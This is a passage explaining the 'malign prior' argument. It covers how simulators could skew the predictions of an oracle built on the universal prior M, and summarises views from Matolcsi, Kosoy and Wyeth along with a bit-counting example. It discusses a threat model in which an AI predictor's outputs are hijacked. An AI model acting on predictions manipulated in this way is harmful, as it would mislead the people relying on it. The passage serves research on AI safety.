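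In Matolcsi's view, the humans' main mistake was asking for a probability when they needed an expected value. A decision in the real world may affect a large part of the universe, while the same decision in a simulation that takes little compute affects almost nothing. A person who weights outcomes by their importance should therefore act mostly as if the situation were real, even if it probably isn't.

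This shows that an oracle can go wrong in the same way without using $M$, but the number of simulations matters less under $M$ than in Matolcsi's version. Suppose the simulators mark $2^{40}$ places, about a trillion, and write the same data in each. A program that reads one of them needs 40 extra bits to choose it, so all these programs together have the same weight as one program that reads a single marked place. More copies add weight only if the rule chooses places without regard to such marks, because it is then more likely to choose one of a trillion copies than a single copy. Matolcsi notes that in the original argument a single simulation may be enough if it is in a place with a short description.

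In a review of Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy also argues that the problem extends beyond $M$ to speed priors and neural networks. Kosoy names three ingredients of the problem: a preference for simple explanations, enough reasoning power to work out what simulators would do, and hypotheses that refer directly to the reasoner's own observations. Such hypotheses need a rule connecting the laws of physics to the observations, and the simulators' hypothesis has a simpler one.

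Wyeth used to reject the malign-prior argument but came to take it more seriously for a similar reason. Anything that makes predictions about our universe is inside it, but $M$ gives no special weight to the data that reach such a predictor. The honest program therefore needs bits to pick out a predictor's camera rather than, say, the inside of a star. The simulators avoid needing most of those bits because they are interested only in decision makers. Wyeth isn't sure whether this saves enough bits to make up for those needed to specify the simulators' universe. That universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have both a lot of computing power and inhabitants who care about other universes. Wyeth guesses that $M$ probably isn't malign "in practice". LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, a list of posts on the subject last edited in February 2026, includes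 no later response.

If Kosoy and Wyeth are right about the source of the problem, a better prior would weight hypotheses about the world without counting the bits needed to specify the observer's place in it. In the example, this would remove the 200 bits that the honest program uses to specify the camera and the 100 bits that the simulators use to do so. The honest program would then need 300 bits and the simulating program 398.
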